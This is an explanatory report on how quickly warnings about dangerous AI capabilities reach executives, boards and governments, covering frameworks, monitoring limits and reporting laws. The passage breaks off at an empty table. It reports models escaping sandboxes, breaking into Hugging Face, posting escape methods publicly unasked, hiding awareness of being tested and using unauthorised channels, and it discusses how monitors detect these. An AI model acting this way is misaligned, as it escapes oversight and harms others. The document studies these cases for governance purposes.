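# How quickly warnings about dangerous AI capabilities reach the people who can act on them

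## The path from a test result to a decision, and how to time it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The people who run these tests usually cannot stop a model's training or block its release, so a worrying result has to reach someone who can, such as an executive or, to some extent, a board or government. Escalation latency is the time between when a person or monitoring system first detects evidence of a danger and when someone with authority to act hears of it.

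Training usually continues while a warning is being passed to the people who can act on it. Staff may already be using the model in their own work (internal deployment), and the planned release date gets closer. AI companies have published a good deal about how they test and who decides, but much less about how many days each step takes.

### What the tests measure, and when companies run them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington research institute, defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little help to a person with no centrifuges, but could be more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear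 industry.

Companies therefore begin with experts' accounts of how an attack might unfold, and choose tests to match. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on its members' practices, describes three common approaches. The cheapest compares a new model with an older one on standard question sets, which takes days. If the new model scores lower than one the company already considers safe, testing can often stop. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a specific skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and takes between a few days and a couple of weeks once the testers have the model. In a threat simulation, testers stage a large part of an attack. They might give two groups of novices the same series of laboratory tasks, one group with the model's help and one without, and compare how far each gets.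 These simulations cost so much that developers may not run one for every model.

Most of the thorough testing happens near the end of development, before release. Some developers also track simpler scores during training to catch a sudden jump early. Testing before internal deployment is newer. Anthropic used to let its staff use a new version as soon as results from tests during training looked acceptable. In February 2026, it added a 24-hour testing window before wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills.

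Turning a score into a judgement takes several more steps. A company's frontier safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities it tests for, who decides what the results mean, and which levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, require it to strengthen its safeguards or halt. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, a model can reach the "High" cybersecurity threshold by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No single test can confirm that, so OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the capability threshold. Staff report the scores to an internal committee, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a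 "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold prompts a discussion but doesn't determine the outcome.

### Who hears of a result, and what they can do

Suppose a company is training a new model, and the model scores 62 percent on an automated hacking test, above the 50 percent alert level the company had set. The company, the score and the dates below are invented, but the division of powers broadly follows the published frameworks.

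The evaluator who first sees a test result can rerun the test, try different prompts, and check whether the model simply found the answers somewhere, but she can't pause the training run. Her team lead can assign more people to the problem and call in security specialists, but can only ask the training team to wait, because most developers keep their testers separate from the people who build the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This separation shields testers from pressure to ship, but it also means that the people who see the first evidence work in a different department from those who can pause training.

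The result next goes to the internal safety committee, which can demand further tests and recommend safeguards or a delay, though OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject its committee's advice. The chief executive can pause the run, restrict the release or order a complete halt, but can't make a competitor do the same. The board can question the chief executive and, as a last resort, replace them, but it may well hear late. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board learns of the executives' decision on a risk report after they have made it.

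Unlike a company, a government can warn hospitals, power companies and other AI developers and, where the law allows, compel a company to act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing from February. But a government generally can't read a company's internal test scores. It has to rely on someone sending them, or get access to the model to run its own tests, as some government organisations did with Claude Mythos Preview.

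### Four delays, with dates

In the invented case, the model gains the ability on 2 March. Nobody knows, because the next hacking test doesn't run until the night of 12 March. The evaluator reads the score the next morning, suspects a fault in the test, and reruns it. Two outside specialists then review the model's work, and by 17 March she and her team lead agree that the result is real and serious. The committee receives their report on 18 March and spends a day on it. The chief executive hears about the result on 20 March and pauses training on 24 March.

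| Invented date | What happens | Days since the previous row | Name of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The model first has the ability | | |
| 12 March | An overnight test records the score | 10 | Detection delay |
| 17 March | Staff agree that the result is serious | 5 | Recognition delay |
| 20 March | The chief executive hears of it | 3 | Notification delay |
| 24 March | The chief executive pauses training | 4 | Decision delay |

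Detection delay is the time from when a dangerous ability or event arises until a person or monitoring system detects evidence of it. Recognition delay runs from then until someone understands that the evidence is serious. Notification delay runs from that understanding until someone with authority to act is told, and decision delay runs from then until the action. Escalation latency is recognition delay plus notification delay, which here is 5 + 3 = 8 of the 22 days from ability to action.

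The 8-day figure assumes that the chief executive is the person who can act. The committee knew two days earlier, but in this company it can only recommend. If the board hears on 27 March, the latency to the board is 15 days. If the company writes to the government on 10 April, the latency to the government is 29 days.

The starting date matters just as much. The chief executive heard 18 days after the ability arose, 8 days after the computer recorded the score, 7 days after someone read it, and 3 days after staff agreed on what it meant, so a company that wanted to look quick could truthfully report a delay of 3 days.

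Some real commitments count time only from that late point. Under its policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a risk analysis after "determining" that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those the company has already analysed in public. This is partly reasonable, since a company can't analyse a risk it hasn't identified. But the five days of doubt in the invented case wouldn't count under such wording, and even five months wouldn't. Legal deadlines that run from when a company learns of an event raise a similar question about what counts as learning.

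Measuring the delay from the moment the ability arose would be the most informative choice, but it is close to impossible for real models. Abilities tend to build up over a training run, and testers only sample the run occasionally, so they can usually only place the change between the last reassuring test and the first alarming one. That gap can be wide. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic (2026) lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It has since rewritten that policy, but the trade-off remains. A longer interval allows more careful testing, but an ability could go unseen for most of it if there is no other testing in between.

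### Why the first result is often ambiguous

The invented evaluator was right to suspect her own test, because a high score can come from a faulty test or from answers that leaked into the training data. A low score can also mislead, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have refused to answer. Companies often get around refusals by testing special versions of the model with the refusals largely trained out. Even then, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound" on what people could get the model to do, since they keep finding better ways to use it. Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model had considered this possibility without saying so in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

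Even when a test score is sound, someone still has to work out what it implies about harm in the real world, and this gets harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it explained its February 2026 policy rewrite. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

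The evidence in front of a committee may support both caution and haste, as two results cited by CSIS show. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. These findings can both be correct, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect from later models.

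Anthropic reported the same shift towards judgement calls in assessing AI research ability. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Claude Mythos Preview later scored at or near the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and its staff's opinions of the model.

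All of this lengthens recognition delay, while commercial schedules put pressure on companies to shorten it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, says that testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. It asks companies to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and to describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. If companies routinely published both, outsiders could begin to estimate recognition delay.

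### Measured abilities and harmful behaviour

The invented score is a capability finding, meaning it measures what the model can do. An incident is an event in which the model actually does something harmful or forbidden, during a test or in ordinary use.

One test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview produced both a capability finding and an incident. A simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher received an unexpected email while in a park. This was a serious capability finding, but the model was following instructions. The incident came afterward, when the model posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

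Incidents are much easier to date than test results. They happen at a particular moment and leave logs or outages behind, and sometimes a victim outside the company has its own records. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so both companies could reconstruct what happened. A test score has no outside victim and can stay in an internal file, and the public may see only the final version in a report published at release. Most of the dated public record is therefore about incidents.

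OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, is a rare exception. It reported that tests of Astra, a model not yet released, had shown significant advances "over the past few days", and that OpenAI had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. If those tests were the first sign, recognition took days, and the public heard about a day later. But escalation latency can't be calculated from the announcement, because OpenAI did not give the date of the first alarming score or say when its chief executive or board learned of it.

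The published dates for Claude Mythos Preview have even more gaps. Anthropic wrote that internal use began on 24 February and that "early indications" during training had worried it enough to add the 24-hour review, but it didn't date those indications. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which surfaced later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use but published no timeline for them, so we also don't know how long they took to detect.

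Timings from incidents could overestimate or underestimate how long test results take to lead to a decision. People are already waiting for the result of a scheduled test, and a committee expects a report, so bad results may be reported faster than an accident. But a committee can argue for weeks over a score of 62 percent, while there is little to argue about when a model has broken into another company's systems, once people understand what happened. Companies have not published enough dated test results to show which effect is larger.

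## What company safety frameworks say about who is told and when

Few dated test results are public, so the best guide to how a warning should reach decision-makers is the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. These describe committees and decision-makers in some detail but rarely set a time limit for any step. OpenAI is the main exception. In August and September 2026 it set time limits for responding to alerts about its models' behaviour and for publishing incidents, but not for reporting a dangerous test score to its chief executive or board.

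### How six companies' policies compare

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. The table gives its findings for six of the companies.

| Company | Policy in December 2025 | How the company grades danger | Schedule for tests | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
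| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | High and Critical thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "Critical capability levels" | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Yes | Yes |
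| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds | No | No |

Testing schedules typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. This can shorten the delay in detecting a dangerous capability, but it doesn't affect how quickly people report a result once they have it. The nine recurring elements METR identified across the policies don't include a deadline for telling someone with authority. All six companies did describe some form of internal or external oversight.

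The way a company grades danger affects recognition delay. xAI's policy uses numerical thresholds, which staff can compare with a score in minutes. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young, so someone has to judge which of four levels a model fits. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which means comparing it with everything else an attacker could use. xAI's method looks quicker, but that helps less if the test comes late or the result doesn't require any action, and xAI is the only one of the six companies without a testing schedule or conditions for halting development.

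These policies also change often. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by 8 July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

### OpenAI's route from a test score to the chief executive

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must run automated tests before it releases any frontier model. It must do the same for any agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. Smaller updates must also be tested if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI can also choose to test a model at a point during training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

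In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test as often as needed to catch any real change in ability, including whenever a model's effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The 2025 version has no such trigger, so a model can change more between tests.

Staff submit the scores in a Capabilities Report to the internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also assesses a Safeguards Report, which sets out the planned protections and the remaining risk, so the same dangerous ability can go before the committee twice. OpenAI saves some time by starting work on safeguards once a model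 "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before the group has ruled.

The power to designate someone could make a large difference to how quickly a warning reaches a person with the authority to act on it. A deputy who works closely with the testers might hear of a result the same day, while a busy chief executive might hear several days later. The framework doesn't name a deputy.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore pause a model before the group has met, or release one without waiting for its advice.

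If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can also ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The framework doesn't define "urgently" in hours or specify who may make the request. In 2023, OpenAI put its Preparedness team in charge of safety drills, which could have shown how long urgent processing takes in practice. OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in the 2025 version, preferring to have testers attack its safeguards continuously.

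### When OpenAI's board and governments hear

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board dates from May 2024 and, according to OpenAI (2025), oversees major model releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. But directors can use these powers only if they know there is something to ask about, and the framework does not specify when leadership must tell them.

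Little is public about the committee's work. On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. So the committee knew by then, but OpenAI didn't say when the committee had first heard.

A warning may need to reach more than one board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places the safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The May 2026 document, which is unrelated to Microsoft's policy of the same name, describes how OpenAI complies with Californian and European law. For the purposes of European law, the board of a separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the most serious risks.

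The same document outlines OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge its severity, notify the appropriate internal teams, investigate, and determine whether the law requires a report. If it does, OpenAI will send one to the authorities "within the required deadlines", so lawmakers determine the number of days. OpenAI sets its own timeframes only for paperwork. It decides every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update, and it publishes its reasons for major changes to the framework within 30 days.

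That reporting procedure is for incidents, but the timing for worrying test results is loose. For example, when OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 about Astra's hacking ability, it wrote that it "will work with" government agencies to test the model, but gave no date on which any agency had been or would be told.

### What became of the Preparedness team

In the 2023 framework, this route began with a dedicated Preparedness team, which researched and monitored the risks, ran evaluations and sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and included OpenAI's denial on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that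 the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts differ more over the word "disbanded" than over how the work was reassigned. TNW pointed out that OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

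The rest of the route is intact on paper. The 2025 framework doesn't specify which team writes the Capabilities Report, and the powers of the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board don't depend on the Preparedness team. OpenAI also kept applying the framework. It issued its warning about Astra a week or so after the reported break-up. On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence took a different path from before.

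The reorganisation could speed up warnings or slow them down. TNW observed that warnings can pile up in a central team, and specialists who sit with the engineers may spot a problem sooner. But some dangers involve more than one specialty. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could get past the monitoring the company relies on to track every other risk. If different people are responsible for different risks, someone still has to notice when two moderate findings add up to a severe one.

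OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change. In August the company wrote, in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI set new time limits after the Hugging Face break-in, and the shortest apply while a model is working on a task. Automated monitors check the model's actions and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI designed the monitors to alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the monitors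 and staff meet both limits, no more than an hour passes between detection and a pause.

The rule also lets the staff who receive the page stop the run themselves, so the warning reaches someone with authority in the first 30 minutes, and the second 30 minutes are decision delay. Work stops unless staff can show that there is no danger, whereas on the ordinary route it generally continues until a committee finds one. An unclear alert therefore leads to a pause instead of another meeting.

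The rule is narrow, however. OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during evaluations or during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For Astra and similar models, it requires monitoring for all other tool use as well. Only misaligned or dangerous actions trigger the alerts, so a purely numerical result, such as a score of 62 percent on a hacking test, would still have to go through the Safety Advisory Group.

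OpenAI's 30-minute limit also starts only when a monitor notices something, so the company could meet it every time even if detection took longer. A chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's real motives, and in September Fortune reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra had found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour.

OpenAI has some evidence that the system would help. It ran its current monitors on records from the July incident and found that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, so a one-hour response would have been fast enough. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

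The company is also rewriting parts of its incident response plan to clarify when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases, which would remove the delay of waiting for a human decision.

### Deadlines for telling the public

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, covers cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Safety and alignment teams then review the case and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days (at least 8 calendar days) and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve (at least 16 calendar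 days). Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it is still investigating, but it may have to withhold details because of legal or security obligations.

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident, but whose colleagues overrule them, can take the matter to senior leadership. This depends on an employee being willing to pursue it, and Fried and Sabin mention no deadline for leadership to answer.

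The targets don't cover the time before OpenAI starts counting, which can be most of the delay. Alongside the framework, OpenAI released reports on six cases of behaviour it said it had observed in the last six months. Fried and Sabin dated the earliest incident to October. If both accounts are right, more than four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed that incident, and faster publication would not have shortened that wait.

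Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI had made a similar argument shortly before. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, TNW objected that the company had already signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

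### Equivalents at Anthropic

Anthropic's nearest counterpart to the 30-minute rule is an emergency alerting and response system that employees can use to report incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. Anthropic lists the system among its voluntary commitments but gives no response time.

For slower-moving risks, Anthropic relies on risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains its decisions to continue developing and deploying them. Executives normally decide before the board hears. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes an exception for cases where the argument for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. In those cases, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an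 independent body that elects members of the board. Whether directors hear early therefore depends on the kind of argument executives use rather than on how severe a result is.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and added a requirement to brief it regularly. A warning now has a second path out of the executive team, although Anthropic's summary of the change doesn't give the frequency of the briefings.

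In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the "veto points" among the few commitments in the policy that matter. The chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust each have a veto over big advances in capability. Vetoes work well for releases, because the model is held back while warnings reach the people who decide. They help less when staff are already using the model, because exposure continues until the warning arrives.

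The table collects the time limits that the two companies have set for responding to a danger or publishing it.

| Company | What has to happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A monitor alerts staff after detecting concerning activity | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI | Staff establish that a severe alert is false, or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI | The company publishes a case that is ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
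| OpenAI | The company publishes a case that needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Anthropic | The company publishes a risk analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses certain new risks | 30 days |

These limits apply to telling on-call staff and the public, but none applies to telling a chief executive or a board, who come in between.

### Fixed limits or judgement

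The argument for leaving timing to judgement is that early results are often unclear. A committee cannot work out in 30 minutes, or even six days, whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. A deadline for deciding would encourage staff to choose whichever answer was easier to defend.

False alarms are the other worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors read 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert on one in a thousand. Staff would receive 100 false alerts a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 50 hours to review, or about two people on duty around the clock. Staff may then start to dismiss alerts out of habit. Each unnecessary pause also holds up an expensive training run. OpenAI reduces the load by applying its rule only to the most severe alerts, but this relies heavily on the monitor grading alerts correctly.

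The same uncertainty is also a reason to set fixed time limits. If staff have to report a result only once they are sure of it, they can go on doubting it indefinitely, and a planned launch gives them a reason to. In the invented case of the 62 percent hacking score, staff spent several days deciding whether the result was real. If the company had required them to tell the chief executive within 24 hours of reading any score above the alert level, the chief executive would have heard by 14 March instead of 20 March, and escalation latency would have fallen from eight days to two. The evaluator and her team lead could still have taken until 17 March to agree on what the score meant.

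Outsiders can also check a number more easily than good judgement. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, so readers mostly have to trust the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in response to OpenAI's plan for a reporting framework that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that expanding the law would be more durable. A company that sets its own deadlines can also avoid them. OpenAI's reviewers choose the track for each case, and neither the six-day nor the twelve-day target applies if they call it a "larger investigation".

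Much of this disagreement comes from failing to separate the first response to a test result from the decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Fixed limits suit the first response, because telling the chief executive about an unconfirmed result takes little effort and a short pause is usually easy to reverse. The decision about the threshold takes judgement and sometimes weeks. OpenAI separated the two with Astra, when it paused some work because it could not rule out a Critical rating and confirmed the rating later. Its written rules don't yet require it to tell the chief executive and the board about an unconfirmed score as promptly.

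### Stated routes and actual speed

A framework is good evidence of the route a company intends warnings to take. Outsiders can use it to see who has the power to stop a model and to find gaps, such as no deadline for telling the board bad news. But it is poor evidence of how quickly warnings travel. For example, OpenAI published the document that describes how its staff triage and escalate possible incidents on 28 May 2026. At about the same time, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and the significance of this was still not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July.

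Measuring speed would require records of when each step happened. OpenAI's paging system presumably creates these records for every severe alert, so the company could publish how often its staff meet the 30-minute limit and how long they take when they miss it.

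## What the law requires companies to report, and how soon

OpenAI's incident plan leaves it to lawmakers to decide how soon the company reports to the authorities. In the main rules written for AI developers, the fixed deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but they apply only after something has gone wrong and, in most cases, somebody has been hurt. A company that learns from a test that its unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon has no fixed deadline for telling a government. Its duties to report what a model can do depend instead on the calendar and the model's release date.

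The main rules come from California, New York and the European Union. In a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US federal requirement to disclose alarming abilities or behaviour that haven't yet caused concrete harm.

### Incidents that companies must report

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives four definitions of such an incident:

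- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

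The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading human control.

Only the deception category covers incidents in which no one was harmed, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A company may have to report a model that hides its actions from its monitors during ordinary coding work, but not if the model does so in such a test.

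New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories (New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. On 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

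The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

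The Act doesn't say how many days count as undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for each type of incident. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
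|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same kind of developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
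| California and New York, urgent cases | The same developers, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point |
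| EU code | Signatories, to the AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of their model's involvement |
| EU code | The same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | The same | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | The same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | The same |

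Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills, and the company finds out on 10 March 2027. In California and New York, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it leads to injury or other harm. Under the EU code, the company should tell the AI Office by 15 March.

### When the clock starts

Almost all of these deadlines run from when the company learns of an event, not from when it happened. Like OpenAI's own time limits, they therefore don't limit how long the company takes to detect the event.

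The laws also differ in how sure a company must be before it has to report. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. An engineer reads the first strange log on 1 March 2027. By 5 March the security team has good reason to believe that the agent was responsible, and on 20 March an investigation confirms it. The patient is recovering and the agent is offline, so nobody is in imminent danger.

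In New York, the report would be due on 8 March, 72 hours after the team had grounds for a reasonable belief. The EU code also covers cases when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, so the natural reading is that the report would be due on 10 March. California's deadline depends on the meaning of "discovering", which the law doesn't define. The report would be due by 20 March if the company discovered the incident on 5 March, or by 4 April if it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended.

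According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed following California, with a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators won the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a company can't put off reporting while it investigates further to be certain. This gives companies some reason to shorten recognition delay, though they still make the initial judgement about what their evidence shows.

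Officials decide who else receives a company's report. California's emergency office or attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, and New York's office may pass them to other public bodies. The reporting provisions set no deadline for passing reports on, so a company could report on time while the hospitals or power companies at risk are still waiting for a warning.

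### What companies must report about a model's abilities

Companies must also report some risks to governments before anything goes wrong. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can choose another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. New York has the same three-month rule, but its office must agree to any different schedule. California accepts these summaries through the same online portal as incident reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and both kinds of report are confidential.

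These summaries are the closest thing to an early warning in state law, because they are due whether or not the company releases the model. But they only have to cover risks from internal use. A company that finds its model can help novices make a weapon might reasonably conclude that its own vetted staff won't misuse it, and its summary may then include little about the finding.

California also requires companies to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information removed and why. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count as release, so it doesn't make the report due.

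The EU has more of these duties. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model qualifies as having "systemic risk", or after the company learns that it will. The Act defines systemic risks as large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used enough computing power. The Commission therefore learns from the notice that a very capable model exists or is on its way, but not whether it has done badly on a particular safety test.

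A company that has signed the code must also give the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of approving it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of danger. So the AI Office may get a forecast of a dangerous ability months before a test confirms it, which none of the incident rules provide.

The most detailed document is the Model Report, which covers the results of all evaluations relevant to a model's systemic risks and the company's reasons for considering those risks acceptable. The company must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. The company can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. After release, the company must update the report if its argument for safety no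 longer holds. It only has to finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time", but must send the new version within five business days of approving it.

### One alarming result, rule by rule

An invented case shows how these rules would apply. On Monday 1 March 2027, an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen during a test. Staff confirm the result a week later. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody has been harmed. The company is large enough for every rule above to apply and has signed the EU code. It plans to release the model in California and Europe on 1 June. It sent its latest summaries of internal risk to both states on 15 February.

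| Rule | Does the company have to report the finding? | Due date | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
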